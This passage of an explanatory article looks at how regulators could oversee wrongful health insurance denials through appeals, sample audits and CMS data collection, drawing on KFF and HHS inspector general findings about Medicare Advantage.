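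Appeals take an overseer little work because patients and doctors find the errors. In an audit, the overseer has to find them, but checking a sample takes far less time than reviewing every denial. At 20 minutes each, 250 files would take 83 hours, compared with nearly 1.4 million hours for all of the 2024 denials. The inspector general's reviewers probably needed much longer per file, since some cases went to three doctors. Their report came out almost three years after the denials. An audit also needs more files to produce estimates for smaller groups. The inspector general's sample was too small to estimate how common each cause of wrongful denial was across the insurers.

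### Data that nobody acts on

KFF noted that the federal government has not used the HealthCare.gov denial figures to oversee insurers. CMS has expressed interest in using the data for compliance work, but the aim is to make the figures more accurate. For plan year 2027, it is asking insurers for more data, including data on decisions made before treatment. State regulators already receive fuller information on denials, prior authorisation and appeals from many insurers through their national association, but according to KFF, the association doesn't share the full data with CMS or the public.

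In 2018, the inspector general recommended that CMS pay closer attention to Medicare Advantage contracts with extremely high reversal rates or low appeal rates, which would have made a lack of appeals a reason to investigate. CMS agreed but had not carried out the recommendation by March 2022. In June 2026, the inspector general asked CMS to regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and any contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation. It began a pilot for more detailed data this year and expects to require reporting from 2027, but KFF thinks those data won't be available for several years.

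CMS also audits some Medicare Advantage insurers every year and reads a sample of their denials. In 2015, it cited 56% of the audited contracts for inappropriate denials and 45% for sending denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information. A citation doesn't show how common the problem was, and the HHS Office of Inspector General notes that CMS doesn't calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from these reviews. If CMS reviewed enough randomly chosen denials and published the share that were wrong, it could compare insurers whose members appeal often with those whose members rarely appeal.
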